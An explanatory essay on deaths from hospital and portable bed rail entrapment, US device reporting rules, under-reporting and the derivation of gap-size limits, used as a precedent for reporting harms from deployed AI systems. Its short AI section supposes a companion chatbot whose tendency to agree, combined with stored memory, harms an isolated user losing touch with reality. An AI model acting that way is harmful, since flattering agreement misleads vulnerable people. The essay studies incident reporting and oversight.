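# Reporting deaths from hospital bed rails as a precedent for reporting harms from deployed AI systems

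## Bed rail entrapment, device regulation and the comparison with AI

A bed rail is a rigid bar along the side of a bed, which hospitals, nursing homes and families use mainly to keep people from falling out. A person's head, neck or chest can get caught in a gap around the rail, the mattress or the frame. This is called entrapment, and people have died from it. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates the rails of hospital beds as medical devices, while the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) regulates most portable rails, which people buy separately and fit to an ordinary bed. The FDA has collected reports of entrapment since 1985, and in 2006 it used them to recommend limits on the size of the gaps. This history is relevant to how regulators and companies would learn of harms from AI systems when those harms appear only once people are using the systems.

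People still die in bed rails. On 19 November 2026 the CPSC and a Chinese company trading as Xentrawave recalled about 2,114 portable rails of two models, which Xentrawave had sold on Amazon. Earlier that year an 89-year-old woman had died of asphyxiation after she became trapped between one of these rails and a mattress (CPSC, *Xentrawave Recalls Adult Portable Bed Rails*, 2026). Owners can get a refund by sending in a photograph of the destroyed rail. The rails violated a mandatory federal standard that covers portable rails made after 21 August 2023 (CPSC, *Adult Portable Bed Rails*). The model involved in the death was nevertheless on sale from May 2025 to March 2026, and the recall came about eight months after sales ended. In March 2026 the CPSC had also announced a recall of 122,000 rails from another seller after two deaths (CPSC, *Vive Health Recalls Adult Portable Bed Rails*, 2026).

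### How a rail kills

Hospitals first used rails in the 1800s, for psychiatric patients at risk of falling, and preventing falls is still the main reason for raising them. Hignett (2010), in *Conflicting Benefits and Hazards of Hospital-Style Bed Rails*, describes a night-time survey of 1,092 patients in seven hospitals in England and Wales. Full-length rails were up for 26% of the patients. Of those rails, nurses had raised 74% because they thought the patient might fall, and only 5% were up because the patient had asked. Yet Hignett found no evidence that rails prevent falls or injuries. According to the FDA's *A Guide to Bed Safety*, rails can also help patients turn over, give them a hand-hold for getting out of bed and make them feel secure. Hignett found no study that had measured these benefits.

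Most of the people who become trapped are frail, elderly or confused. The FDA's *Entrapment Hazards with Hospital Bed Side Rails* (1995), a safety alert to hospitals and nursing homes, listed confusion, restlessness and lack of muscle control as conditions that put a patient at high risk. Staff often raise the rails for these same patients. In the English and Welsh survey, confused patients were four to seven times as likely as others to have their rails up. Confused people may therefore be overrepresented among the dead partly because they are behind a rail more often, as well as because of how they move.

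A dangerous gap may appear only when someone is in the bed. When a patient rolls against the edge of a mattress, the edge sinks and the whole mattress can slide towards the far side, which widens the space beside the near rail just when a head or a hip is next to it. Raising the head of the bed also changes the spaces. The FDA's *Hospital Bed System Dimensional and Assessment Guidance to Reduce Entrapment* (2006) adds that gaps can also develop over time, as mattresses soften, rails work loose, or hospitals fit new mattresses that the bed was not designed for. Powered air mattresses, which relieve pressure on the skin, are a particular problem because they compress so easily. A bed that is within the FDA's limits with its original mattress may be dangerous with one of these. In the survey that Hignett describes, patients on electric beds or alternating-pressure mattresses were also three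 times as likely to have their rails raised.

Parker and Miles (1997), in *Deaths caused by bedrails*, sorted 74 deaths from the CPSC's files by how the person was trapped. In 70%, the person was caught between the mattress and the rail with their face pressed against the mattress. Another 18% died with their neck compressed inside the rail. The remaining 12% had slid partly off the bed, and the rail held them with their neck bent or chest squeezed. Much later deaths involving portable rails look similar. In the CPSC's *Safety Standard for Adult Portable Bed Rails* (2023), staff could identify the location of 214 fatal entrapments, and 200 of them were between the rail and the mattress.

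Medical examiners usually attributed the portable-rail deaths to positional asphyxia. *Fatal Asphyxia in the Head-down Position* (D'Elia, Da Broi and colleagues, 2025), a case report on a farmer who died wedged in the tank of a vineyard sprayer, defines this as asphyxia that occurs when the body stays for a prolonged time in a position that interferes with breathing. The air around the victim is normal, and no heavy object has fallen on the chest. The victim got into the position by accident and cannot get out, and most forensic writers make that inability part of the definition. In a bed, much of the force comes from the person's own weight. The person can die even if the airway stays open. The CPSC points out that the vessels carrying blood to and from the brain run through soft, poorly protected tissue, so pressure on the neck can kill even while the bed supports part of the body. A healthy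 adult would push up and climb free, but someone with dementia, paralysis or very weak muscles often cannot.

*Pictures of Fatal Bedrail Entrapment* (Miles and Parker, 1998) describes a death recorded by a ceiling camera, with times taken from the clock on the tape. A nurse centred a semiconscious man with a head injury on his bed. Ten minutes later his leg was moving into the space between the upper and lower rails. After two more minutes he was hanging with his chest lodged in a six-inch gap between the upper rail and the mattress frame. Staff found him 14 minutes after that and could not revive him. The same letter describes a small, confused elderly woman who died in a four-inch gap, measured with the mattress pushed against the opposite rail. Her bed had an alarm that sounded when a patient's movement pulled a cord out of a box, but she slid down without pulling it.

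Both patients had survived an entrapment shortly before the fatal one, and staff had twice found the woman trapped. These near misses, events that could have caused serious harm but did not, were better warnings than the alarm.

### Review before sale and surveillance after it

US law sorts medical devices into three classes by risk, and the FDA's *Regulatory Controls* sets out the duties that go with each. General controls apply to all classes, with some exemptions. They include registration with the FDA, good manufacturing practice, recalls, and reports of adverse events, in which a device malfunctioned or caused a death or serious injury, or may have done so. Class II devices may also be subject to special controls, such as performance standards. Class III devices, which carry the highest risk, need premarket approval, which requires the manufacturer to show with scientific evidence that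 the device is safe and effective.

Most class II devices go through a lighter process called premarket notification, or 510(k), after the section of the statute. According to the FDA's *How to Study and Market Your Device*, the manufacturer has to show that the new device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on the market in intended use, technology and, where needed, performance in tests.

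Powered hospital beds are in class II, and on 21 January 1998 the FDA exempted them even from this step, in *Medical Devices; Exemptions From Premarket Notification; Class II Devices* (1998). Two months earlier, Congress had ordered the agency to list the class II devices that did not need it. The FDA considered, among other factors, whether a type of device had a significant history of risks from its design, and whether users could readily detect a dangerous change before it caused harm. On both factors, the exemption for beds is hard to reconcile with the FDA's 1995 alert, which warned of deaths in the spaces between rail and mattress. A gap that opens under a patient's weight at night is not easy to see on inspection. The notice gives no reasons for individual devices. One possible reason is that, as the FDA said in the alert, the number of reported incidents was small relative to the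 number of patients who use hospital beds. The FDA's final rule of November 1998, which has the same title, answers eight sets of comments, but none of the points in it is about beds.

The exemption was common for this kind of product. The 2006 guidance covers ten types of bed, stretcher and patient-transfer device, and eight of them are exempt from premarket notification. The FDA's *Product Classification* database still lists the powered adjustable bed as exempt. Makers of these beds are still subject to the general controls, so they must report deaths and follow the manufacturing rules.

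The exemption should not be blamed for the deaths, though, because powered beds needed a 510(k) until 1998, and by then the FDA had been receiving entrapment reports for 13 years. The review compared new beds with older ones, so a new bed with the same gap as its predecessors could pass. The fatal gap may also lie between one company's rail and another company's mattress, which a review of either product alone could miss. Parker and Miles noted that rails, mattresses and beds were often separate products that somebody assembled later. A stricter review might have caught some bad rails, such as those with wide spaces between the bars, but many of the other hazards could be found only after sale, through reports from the places where people slept in the beds.

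Even those reports did not all go to one agency. A portable rail for an ordinary bed, if it is not otherwise a medical device, belongs to the CPSC wherever the bed stands, including in a nursing home. A rail that is an accessory to a hospital bed belongs to the FDA. The two agencies have therefore kept separate files on the same way of dying. The main dates are these:

- **1985:** The FDA's record of entrapment reports begins.
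- **August 1995:** The FDA issues its safety alert, at a time when no universal standard exists for the design of hospital bed rails.
- **January 1998:** The FDA exempts powered hospital beds from premarket notification.
- **1999:** The FDA, other government bodies, care organisations, patient advocates and manufacturers form the Hospital Bed Safety Workgroup.
- **March 2006:** The FDA publishes its guidance, with recommended limits on four kinds of gap.
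- **July 2023:** The CPSC publishes a mandatory standard for portable rails.
- **November 2026:** The CPSC announces the Xentrawave recall.

The alert came ten years after the first reports, and the limits came more than ten years after the alert. Reports continued afterwards. The FDA's *Hospital Beds* page lists a total of 901 by the start of 2013, including 531 deaths.

### The comparison with AI

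A deployed AI system is an AI model, with the software around it, in use outside its developer's tests. Several parties put it together, as with a hospital bed. The developer builds the model. A deployer, often a different organisation, adds its own instructions, data and connected software, and users bring circumstances that neither of them chose. A test of the model alone can miss a harm that depends on this combination, just as an inspection of an empty bed can miss a gap that opens under a sleeper's weight.

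In a hypothetical case, a developer tests a chatbot in short conversations with people who are well. A deployer then adds a memory of earlier conversations and sells it as a companion, and one buyer is isolated and losing touch with reality. If that person comes to harm, the cause may be a combination of the model's tendency to agree, the stored memory and the person's state of mind, of which the developer tested only the first. Determining how many real AI harms have this structure requires evidence about AI, which is not in the bed rail record because the FDA and the CPSC were writing about beds. The analogy may hold for one part of the system and fail for another.

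The comparison covers reporting, finding the pattern, and correction. Reporting depends on someone who notices the harm, connects it with the product, and has a duty or reason to tell a regulator. A nurse who finds a patient wedged against a rail sees the injury and its likely cause at once, but the family of the chatbot's user might see the injury and never read the conversations.

Finding the pattern in individual reports means identifying something a designer can change. For beds, this was which gap was involved and how wide it was. The FDA complained in 2006 that reports often left out these details, so it learned only that an event had taken place. An AI system has no gap to measure, so a useful incident report would need some other description that is exact enough to act on.

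A bed rail recall has to reach products that people already own. Each of Xentrawave's customers has to hear of the recall, stop using the rail, destroy it and request a refund. A developer that runs an AI model on its own servers can change it for every user at once. It cannot do this with an open-weight model, because anyone can download and keep the model's parameters.

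## Who had to report an entrapment, and what the counts show

Frances Flynn died in a nursing home in Sacramento, California, in May 2004. The home called her son to say she had died during the night, and he assumed the death was natural. A few days later a funeral director called to say the coroner needed to do an autopsy. Flynn had become stuck between her bed rail and the mattress, and the coroner gave the cause of death as sudden cardiac arrest. Her son's account is in KUNC's 2006 public radio story *Bedrails Can Cause Deaths in Frail, Elderly*.

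### What the rules require after a death

Under the FDA's current rules, both the nursing home and the bed's manufacturer must report a death like Flynn's. The nursing home must report as a "user facility", a category that also includes hospitals, outpatient centres and home health care groups, but not physicians' offices. Congress created the duty for user facilities in the Safe Medical Devices Act of 1990. Manufacturers had already had a similar duty since 1984. The deadlines below come from the FDA's *Mandatory Reporting Requirements*.

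| Who reports | What | To whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| User facility | Death | FDA and manufacturer | 10 work days |
| User facility | Serious injury | Manufacturer (FDA only if the manufacturer is unknown) | 10 work days |
| User facility | Summary of the year's reports | FDA | 1 January |
| Manufacturer | Death, serious injury, or a malfunction that could cause either if it happened again | FDA | 30 calendar days |
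| Manufacturer | Event that needs urgent remedial action, or a type of event that the FDA has asked about | FDA | 5 work days |
| Importer | Death or serious injury | FDA and manufacturer | 30 calendar days |

The threshold for reporting a death is low. A home must report if it has information that reasonably suggests the bed may have contributed. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Medical Device Reporting* (2021) includes deaths that result from user error, so a home that fitted the wrong mattress must still report. The ten work days start when medical staff learn of the event, for example when a nurse finds a patient dead against the rail.

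However, the home need not report a death if someone qualified to make a medical judgement, such as a nurse or a risk manager, reasonably concludes that the bed did not cause or contribute to it. That conclusion may be too easy to reach if the patient was frail and the official cause of death was cardiac arrest. The home must keep the reasoning on file for two years, and FDA staff can ask to see it.

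If Flynn had survived with a serious injury, the home would have had to tell the manufacturer but not the FDA, provided it knew who the manufacturer was. If a nurse had freed her unhurt, the home would not have had to tell anyone. Staff twice found one of Miles and Parker's patients trapped before the entrapment that killed her. Today's rules would not have required the facility to report either earlier entrapment unless it seriously injured her.

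Manufacturers have to report some events in which nobody was hurt, but only if the device malfunctioned, which the regulation defines as failing to meet its specifications or to perform as intended. A rail that collapses has clearly malfunctioned. But if the rail holds and the mattress sinks beside it under a patient's weight, both products may be performing as their makers intended. On that reading, nobody has to report a near miss in a bed that is poorly sized but not broken. People sometimes report near misses anyway, and by the start of 2013 the FDA had 220 reports of cases in which staff stepped in to prevent an injury.

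The manufacturer must do more of the investigating. In the June 2026 version of the eCFR, the government's continuously updated online text of federal regulations, *If I am a manufacturer, what reporting requirements apply to me?* requires the company to investigate each event, evaluate the cause and obtain any information the facility left out. The shorter deadline of five work days applies when an event calls for action to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to public health, or when the FDA has asked in writing for such reports (eCFR, *in which circumstances must I submit a 5-day report?*).

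A facility has to report only what it reasonably knows. The list in the eCFR's *what information must I submit in my individual adverse event reports?* includes the patient's age, gender and weight, the device's model, serial number and approximate age, and a description of the event. It has no separate item for the width of the gap or the position of the rail, so the FDA learns these only if someone includes them in the description.

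A family caring for someone at home has no duty to report. Relatives can tell the FDA by telephone or on a form through MedWatch, its voluntary reporting programme, but they would first have to know that a hospital bed is a medical device and that the FDA wants to hear about entrapments. They might be more likely to complain to the manufacturer, whose 30 days to report start with information from any source. A distributor that receives a complaint must keep a record of it but does not have to report it.

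The FDA publishes reports in a database called MAUDE (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience) after removing patients' personal details and trade secrets. It is not allowed to disclose which facility sent a report, with a few exceptions such as enforcement and requests from Congress. Filing a report is not in itself an admission that the device or the staff caused the death.

### Why reports went missing

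Larry Kessler, who directed the FDA's Office of Science and Engineering Laboratories, said in 2006 that many nursing homes and hospitals did not know they were supposed to report, and that others may have been afraid of legal liability or bad publicity, according to KUNC. The anonymity rule only partly addresses those fears, because it keeps a facility's name out of the public database but does not prevent lawsuits such as the one Flynn's son brought against the nursing home.

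Auditors had been finding the same problems with reporting for 20 years. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, asked a nationally representative sample of community hospitals about their most significant problems with ten kinds of device during 1984. Hospitals had not reported 99% of these problems to the FDA (GAO's *Medical Devices* (1986)). They had told an outside organisation, usually the manufacturer or a distributor, about roughly half. GAO's *Medical Devices* (1987), a summary of testimony on the survey, gives the share as 51%. Hospitals told an outside organisation about less than half of the problems that had injured a patient, and most of the reports they did make were by word of mouth.

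Applying the 99% to deaths in beds would be wrong, because only 9% of the problems in the survey had injured anyone and hospitals had no legal duty to report in 1984. GAO later summarised the survey as showing that the more serious problems were less likely to reach the FDA, although one would expect deaths to get more attention than worn-out parts.

Manufacturers did not report reliably at the time either. GAO's *Medical Devices* (1989) found that only about 25% of the manufacturers that the FDA expected to report did so in any given year.

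The 1990 act was supposed to fix this by requiring reports from the facilities where the harm happened. The Congressional Budget Office predicted about 40,000 additional reports a year. GAO's *Medical Device Reporting* (1997) found that user facilities had sent about 3,200 a year from fiscal year 1992 to 1995. Over those four years, facilities reported 978 deaths to the FDA and manufacturers reported 5,976, even though manufacturers get most of their information from health care facilities. Some of the difference is legitimate, since manufacturers then had to forward every event that a health professional told them about, even if they believed their device was not involved. An FDA official called the difference a gross estimate of possible under-reporting, and the agency had not tried to refine it.

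Ignorance of the law was part of the problem. In 1992 the FDA mailed its tentative rules to more than 150,000 facilities and individuals. The following year, health departments in Colorado, Texas and Massachusetts surveyed 468 facilities, and only 46% knew about the requirements. The FDA also reviewed the written reporting procedures of 119 facilities and found that 9 were consistent with its rules. Officials thought that facilities might have lost the mailing or thrown it away, and that people who had read it had since changed jobs. They also mentioned fear of liability, especially when user error caused the problem. Fitting a mattress that leaves a gap beside the rail could easily be seen as user error.

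The FDA caused some of the confusion. It did not publish the final regulation until December 1995, and the regulation took effect in July 1996, more than five years after the act. The FDA also struggled with the reports it received. Nearly half of the facility reports from those four years did not give the patient's outcome, and the law had not required most of those reports. Malfunction reports were the only kind that could have warned the FDA before someone was hurt. According to GAO, some 48,900 of them from manufacturers were waiting to be entered by April 1995, because the FDA lacked the money to enter them and put deaths and injuries first.

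Facilities' reports were late about as often in 2007 as in 1995. GAO found that 40% of the death and serious injury reports required from facilities were late as of August 1995. The Inspector General of the Department of Health and Human Services, which includes the FDA, found that 39% were late in 2007, as HealthLeaders reported. The FDA's device centre rarely acted when reports were late, according to Becker's Spine Review's *HHS Report Criticizes Oversight of Device Safety by FDA Device Center*. The Inspector General did not estimate how many reports were missing altogether (Health Imaging's *OIG asserts FDA's CDRH is not efficient*).

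In December 2015 the FDA inspected 17 hospitals and issued notices of deficiencies to 15. Twelve had failed to report deaths or injuries promptly (KFF Health News' *FDA Faults 12 Hospitals For Failing To Disclose Injuries, Deaths*). The FDA had chosen hospitals that had known safety problems or had not reported an event that the agency learned of from someone else (Squire Patton Boggs' *FDA working to enforce medical device adverse event reporting in hospitals*, 2016), so these figures are not a national rate. The agency still believed that the hospitals "are not unique" (quoted in Kern's *FDA Wants To Improve Hospital Medical Device Reporting*, 2016), because it received few reports relative to the number of facilities in the country.

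The hospitals faced no penalty, according to The Cancer Letter's *FDA Finds Lapses in Reporting of Patient Harm, Deaths*. Jeffrey Shuren, who directed the FDA's device centre, acknowledged that the agency had not enforced the reporting requirements on hospitals and other facilities (Sanborn, in *FDA zeroes in on hospitals that underreport medical device-related injuries, deaths*). A facility concerned that a report might lead to a lawsuit would therefore have had little reason to file one, beyond conscience and habit.

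### What the 1995 alert did to the count

These audits cover devices in general, and the share of entrapment deaths reported to the FDA is unknown, but the agency's own counts give some indication. It received reports of 68 deaths from January 1990 to August 1995, or about 12 a year (FDA's 1995 alert), and about 350 from 1995 to mid-2006, or roughly 30 a year. Kessler told Braun in an interview in *FDA Bed Safety Guidance* that reports had increased after the alert, which suggested to him that the FDA had "tapped into an important health issue".

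The deaths themselves probably did not become two and a half times as common. The alert told hospitals to inspect their beds and eliminate dangerous gaps, which should have reduced deaths if it had any effect. It also told nursing homes, hospices, risk managers and others how to report an entrapment, and many of them had probably not thought of it as something to report before. But the binding regulation took effect only 11 months after the alert, so some of the increase may be due to the regulation, and the totals are too coarse to separate its effect from the alert's.

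If the true number of deaths stayed about the same, the FDA was hearing of at most 40% of them before the alert (12 out of 30). The share would be lower if reporting remained incomplete afterwards, and in 2006 federal officials believed they were still seeing only a fraction.

Reports were even scarcer in the 1980s. The FDA had counted 413 deaths by January 2006, and subtracting those reported since 1990 leaves perhaps 10 to 20 for all of 1985 to 1989. This estimate is rough because the figure of 350 is rounded. Facilities had no duty to report in those years, and most manufacturers did not report.

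Reported deaths rose after the 1995 alert, but that doesn't mean the alert made beds more dangerous. Reports to a new register of AI incidents would also rise as people found out about it, and the increase could be misread in the same way.

### Whether deaths fell after 2006

The FDA had counted 413 deaths by the start of 2006, shortly before it published its guidance. The total rose to 480 by the start of 2009 (FDA) and 531 by the start of 2013, so 67 deaths were reported in the first three years and 51 in the next four. Near misses reported in each period can be calculated the same way.

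| Period | Deaths reported | Deaths per year | Near misses reported | Near misses per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1985–2005 | 413 | 20 | 158 | 8 |
| 2006–2008 | 67 | 22 | 27 | 9 |
| 2009–2012 | 51 | 13 | 35 | 9 |

Reported deaths were no lower than the long-run average in the first three years after the guidance, then fell by more than 40%.

The long-run average is a poor baseline because it combines the 1980s, when almost no deaths were reported, with the years after the alert. KUNC reported 35 deaths in the 18 months to mid-2006, or 23 a year, which is a better baseline. Excluding those 35, reported deaths averaged more than 30 a year over the preceding ten years. So reported deaths had already fallen by about a quarter before the guidance could have changed many beds.

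The later drop is probably not chance. Of the 118 deaths from 2006 to 2012, 67 occurred in the first three years and 51 in the last four. At a constant rate, about 51 would have occurred in the first three years and 67 in the last four.

Total reports fell from 37 a year to about 25, but reports of near misses, which facilities do not have to file, stayed at about nine a year. If people had simply lost interest in reporting, these voluntary reports would probably have fallen too. This suggests a real fall in deaths, at least in the places the FDA hears from, although the numbers of near misses are small.

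Even if the fall was real, the guidance may not have caused it. Mark Bruley, an accident investigator who helped develop the tests for gaps, told Braun that a hospital bed lasts 15 to 20 years. If facilities replaced their beds at a steady pace, only about a quarter to a third of the beds in use by early 2011, the middle of the last period, would have been newer than the guidance. Even if every new bed had been perfectly safe, replacement alone would not explain a drop of more than 40%. Facilities would also have had to fix or stop using many of their older beds, and the guidance was voluntary.

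Steven Miles, the bioethicist who co-wrote the early papers on bed-rail deaths, said in 2006 that many hospitals and nursing homes had stopped using rails, partly because confused patients tried to climb over them. He also said that the older and more dangerous beds were ending up in home care and hospices. A family that rents such a bed has no duty to report a death in it. Some of the decline in reported deaths could therefore be deaths that moved to settings where the FDA didn't learn of them.

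The count on the FDA's web page still stops at the start of 2013, so it cannot show whether the fall continued. Its 531 deaths, 151 injuries and 220 interventions add up to 902, one more than the stated total of 901. This error makes no difference to the trend, and it must have entered with the reports from 2009 to 2012, because the two earlier sets of figures add up correctly.

### Deaths per bed

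The United States had about 2.5 million hospital and nursing home beds when the FDA revised its bed safety brochure in 2010. With that many beds, the 22 reported deaths a year from 2006 to 2008 come to about 9 per million beds per year, and the rate for 2009 to 2012 is about 5.

Neither figure measures the risk to a person lying behind a rail, because some of the 2.5 million beds are empty at any time and many have no rail raised. Kessler estimated that a million or more people were in a hospital bed on any given day. Using a million as the denominator makes the 2006–2008 rate 22 per million. If rails were up for 26% of those people, as in the English and Welsh survey that Hignett describes, the rate would be about 86 per million. The choice of denominator therefore changes the rate almost tenfold. The rate would presumably be higher still for confused patients.

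The numerator has its own problems. Besides the missing reports, it includes deaths in private homes, whose beds are not among the 2.5 million.

The FDA could find out where in the bed people were getting caught without knowing a rate, but it needed one to find out whether its limits worked, because a fall in deaths could mean safer beds or just fewer rails. Its main reporting system is what the National Academies call passive surveillance, in which the agency waits for reports to arrive. In 1986, GAO suggested that the FDA explore using a representative sample of hospitals instead. With a fixed group of facilities, the FDA could count the beds and rails as well as the accidents, and publicity would have less effect on who reported.

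Kessler told Braun that the FDA would use something similar, a network of 350 facilities called MedSun, to evaluate the guidance. But deaths are rare. If each facility had 200 beds, the network would have covered 70,000 beds, or about 3% of the national total, and at the reported rate it would have seen fewer than one death a year. It could only have measured progress by counting near misses or measuring the gaps in the beds.

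### Death certificates as a second source

The CPSC identified 310 deaths in portable rails between 2003 and 2021. It learned of most of the incidents in its file from death certificates or the reports of medical examiners and coroners. The rest came from sources such as newspaper clippings, consumer complaints, and reports from manufacturers and retailers.

This route does not depend on a nursing home's willingness to report itself. A coroner's office revealed the circumstances of Flynn's death after the home had told her family only that she had died in the night. The route also covers deaths in private homes, where 158 of the 310 deaths occurred, compared with 50 in nursing homes and 40 in assisted living. But it still relies on somebody noticing the rail and writing it down, so a certificate that mentioned only cardiac arrest would not help.

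Death certificates typically reach the CPSC's data two to three years after the initial date of reporting, and in July 2023 the agency was still warning that its figures for 2020 and 2021 were incomplete. They also contain almost no information about people who survive. Only 22 of the CPSC's 332 incidents (7%) were non-fatal, whereas injuries and near misses make up about 41% of the FDA's reports.

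Annual counts from this source are erratic too. Public Citizen, a consumer group that wants a ban on portable rails, lists 14 deaths in 2016, 32 in 2017, 13 in 2018 and 28 in 2019 in its *Outrage of the Month*. It points out that deaths showed no sign of falling after a voluntary standard came out in August 2017. That is correct, but it is little evidence of whether the standard would have worked, because CPSC staff tested rails on the market and found none that complied. The counts vary more from year to year than chance would normally produce at a constant risk, so data collection may have varied as well.

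The two agencies' totals are similar, at about 16 deaths a year for portable rails and 17 for hospital beds between 2006 and 2012. Companies sold only about 180,000 portable rails in 2021, but this doesn't show that the rails are much more dangerous than hospital beds. One year's sales don't give the number in use, and death certificates may catch a larger share of the deaths. A search of death certificates for hospital bed entrapments before and after 2006 would be a better test of whether the FDA's guidance saved lives than the agency's own count, but reports of near misses would still have to come from the staff who were there.

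## How reports were turned into limits on gap sizes

In an August 1995 alert, the FDA sorted the reports into four kinds by where the patient was caught: through the bars of a rail, between two short rails on the same side of the bed, between the rail and the mattress, or in the corner where they meet the headboard or footboard. The FDA told hospitals to leave "no gap wide enough to entrap a patient's head or body", but it did not give figures until March 2006. Until then, nurses had to guess whether a gap was too wide, and manufacturers had no measurement to design to.

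### The case reviews of 1997

Two reviews of entrapment cases appeared in 1997, based on different files. Todd, Ruhl and Gross used the FDA's database and found 111 reports from 1985 to 1995, according to Hignett. They counted a case if a rail had caught, trapped, entangled or strangled a patient in bed, and left out cases in which a cloth restraint might have been responsible. Most of the 111 were probably the same reports that had prompted the alert, since the FDA had received 102 between January 1990 and August 1995.

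For *Deaths caused by bedrails*, Parker and Miles searched the CPSC's death certificates, incident reports and accident investigations from 1993 to 1996. They too excluded deaths involving restraints, in their case vests that tie a patient to the bed. This removed cases where something other than the rail might have killed the patient. They then reconstructed and re-enacted the deaths and made drawings of the main patterns.

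*Rates of Death Associated with Use of Bedrails* (Huffman, 1998), a summary for family doctors, adds detail about the three patterns described earlier. Fifty-one of the 74 people were over 70, and 69% were women. In the deaths within the rail, a latch had failed and the rail had dropped with the patient's head between the vertical bars. In Hignett's slightly different account of the same paper, the rail drops because the patient is struggling to get free. Bars too close together for a head to fit between them would help in either case, but a stronger latch would help only if the latch failed first.

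Some of the patients who slid off the bed had gone through the space between the head rail and the foot rail. Parker and Miles recommended making that space no wider than 6 cm. They published this recommendation nine years before the FDA's guidance, which did not set a limit for that gap.

Miles and Parker acknowledged a weakness in the reconstructions the following year. The drawings relied on brief written reports, because staff had often moved the body before anyone could photograph it. Parker and Miles could not determine the exact mechanism of four of the 74 deaths.

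### Seven zones

In 2000 the Hospital Bed Safety Workgroup, which brought together 38 organisations including manufacturers and the FDA, reviewed the 390 entrapment reports that the FDA had received between January 1985 and March 2000. Todd and colleagues had about two-sevenths as many. An early version of the workgroup's brochure, the FDA's *Bed Rails In Hospitals, Nursing Homes and Home Health Care*, gives the outcomes for nearly the same set. Of 371 incidents up to 1999, 228 were fatal, 87 caused nonfatal injuries and 56 caused no injury.

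The reviewers looked in each report for where in the bed the person was trapped and which part of the body was caught. They identified seven places, which they called zones. The FDA adopted the zones in 2006 and set limits on gap size for four of them.

| Zone | Where | Recommended limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Within the rail | Under 120 mm |
| 2 | Under the rail, between its supports or beside a single support | Under 120 mm |
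| 3 | Between the rail and the mattress | Under 120 mm |
| 4 | Under the rail, at its ends | Under 60 mm, with an angle above 60° |
| 5 | Between two rails on the same side | None |
| 6 | Between the end of a rail and the headboard or footboard | None |
| 7 | Between the headboard or footboard and the end of the mattress | None |

The main advance on the 1995 alert was to separate zones 2, 3 and 4, all of which the alert would have described as between the rail and the mattress. They have to be treated separately because different parts of the body go in first. A head can drop down beside the rail or push out underneath it, so those gaps must be too narrow for a head. At the end of the rail, a neck can slide in sideways while the head stays outside, so the gap there must be narrower still.

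Zones 1 to 4 accounted for about 80% of the entrapments reported to the FDA. Larry Kessler, the FDA official, told Braun that the other zones were left out because the reports did not show clearly enough how people got caught in them and because the workgroup had not reached consensus on them.

Although it is reasonable to begin with the zones that produce the most reports, the space between split rails was already a known hazard. It was one of the four kinds of entrapment in the 1995 alert, and Canada's health department had already issued an alert about split rails in particular. Eleven years later, the FDA was still asking for more reports about it. Consensus also has a drawback when manufacturers are among those who have to agree, although Kessler did not say who had disagreed.

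*Do split-side rails present an increased risk to patient safety?* (Hignett and Griffiths, 2005) offers some support for the FDA's priorities. Hignett and Griffiths coded reports in the FDA's database by type of rail and found that split rails accounted for only 5%. Split-rail incidents were more likely than others to involve the chest or pelvis. Half rails were more often associated with entrapment of the head, neck or face, and with death. However, Hignett and Griffiths could not say which type was most dangerous, because they did not know how many beds had each type.

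The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which writes technical standards for electrical equipment, already had a limit for zone 6 in its standard for powered hospital beds, despite the lack of reports.

### Limits from the size of a body

Reports often left out the width of the gap, so the workgroup took its limits from tables of human body measurements rather than from the narrowest gap that had killed someone. It needed the reports to determine which measurement applied in which zone.

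The limit for the head is based on breadth from ear to ear and is meant to protect people with small heads. The FDA chose 120 mm. In every data source it used, at least 95% of women have heads at least this wide. The limit does not protect everyone. In one country's data, the smallest 1% of women had heads about 95 mm wide, which could fit into a 110 mm gap that meets the limit. The FDA noted that both the workgroup and the IEC had chosen 120 mm.

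For the neck, the FDA started with a woman at the 1st percentile, whose neck is 79 mm across. Necks also compress, by 25% according to a published estimate, which gives 79 × 0.75 ≈ 59 mm. The FDA used 60 mm. The 25% figure comes from a safety standard for expansion gates and may not be exact for an 85-year-old's neck, but the FDA also pointed out that people lose neck muscle as they age, which is another reason to set a small limit.

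Limiting the gap's width is not enough at the end of a rail, where the rail and the mattress can form a V, because a neck that slides into a narrow V gets wedged. The standards that the FDA consulted gave different critical angles, some 60° and others 53°, rounded up to 55°, depending on which force one counts.

A simple calculation reproduces both figures. If a neck, treated as a frictionless cylinder, presses with force W into a symmetrical V of angle θ, each side pushes back with a force of W / (2 sin(θ/2)). This force equals W at 60° and grows as the V narrows, so at 30° it is almost twice W. The horizontal part of the force is W / (2 tan(θ/2)), which equals W at about 53°. The workgroup chose the more cautious 60° after consulting a European standard for swimming pool equipment and doing its own analysis.

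The chest measurement gives a minimum gap size instead of a maximum. Someone who slides feet first between two rails is in danger if the hips go through and the chest does not, so the opening has to be wide enough for a large chest. The FDA used 318 mm, the chest depth of a man at the 95th percentile. It chose men because breast tissue compresses and shrinks with age. Together, the neck and chest measurements suggest that split rails should be either less than 60 mm apart, as Parker and Miles had proposed, or more than 318 mm apart. But the chest figure is relevant mainly to zones 5 and 6, for which the FDA set no limits, so none of the four limits depends on it.

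The FDA excluded children's beds and beds for very heavy patients from its limits on gap sizes because it had not used body measurements for those groups. New York had stricter limits for beds used by people with developmental disabilities.

Most of the numbers predated 2006. The IEC standard, as amended in 1999, already used 120 mm under the rail and 60 mm at the rail's end, but those figures were for a bed without a mattress in place. Most of Parker and Miles's cases had involved the mattress, and the 1995 alert had warned that a patient's weight could open a gap beside it. The reports therefore probably influenced the American limits mainly by getting the mattress included in the measurements, and less by determining any of the distances.

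### Measuring a gap that changes

Including the mattress made the gaps harder to measure, because they change under a patient's weight. The workgroup therefore designed a tool that presses on the mattress as a head would. The tool has a cone, 120 mm across at its wide end, and a detachable cylinder 60 mm thick. Together they weigh 15 pounds (6.8 kg), which represents 12 pounds for an adult's head and 3 for the neck.

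To test zone 3, the tester pushes the mattress as far from the rail as it will go, lays the cone in the gap and lets it sink under its own weight. The bed fails if the line across the middle of the cone's wide face is level with the mattress surface or below it, because the widest part of a small head would have gone in. For zone 1, the tester tries to pull the cone through the openings in the rail with a force of 12 pounds. The zone 2 test uses the same force, but the tester first raises and lowers the sections of the bed to find the position with the largest gap. For zone 4, the tester rests the cone on the mattress and slides the cylinder towards the end of the rail. Red and green areas on the cylinder show whether a neck would wedge at the point of contact.

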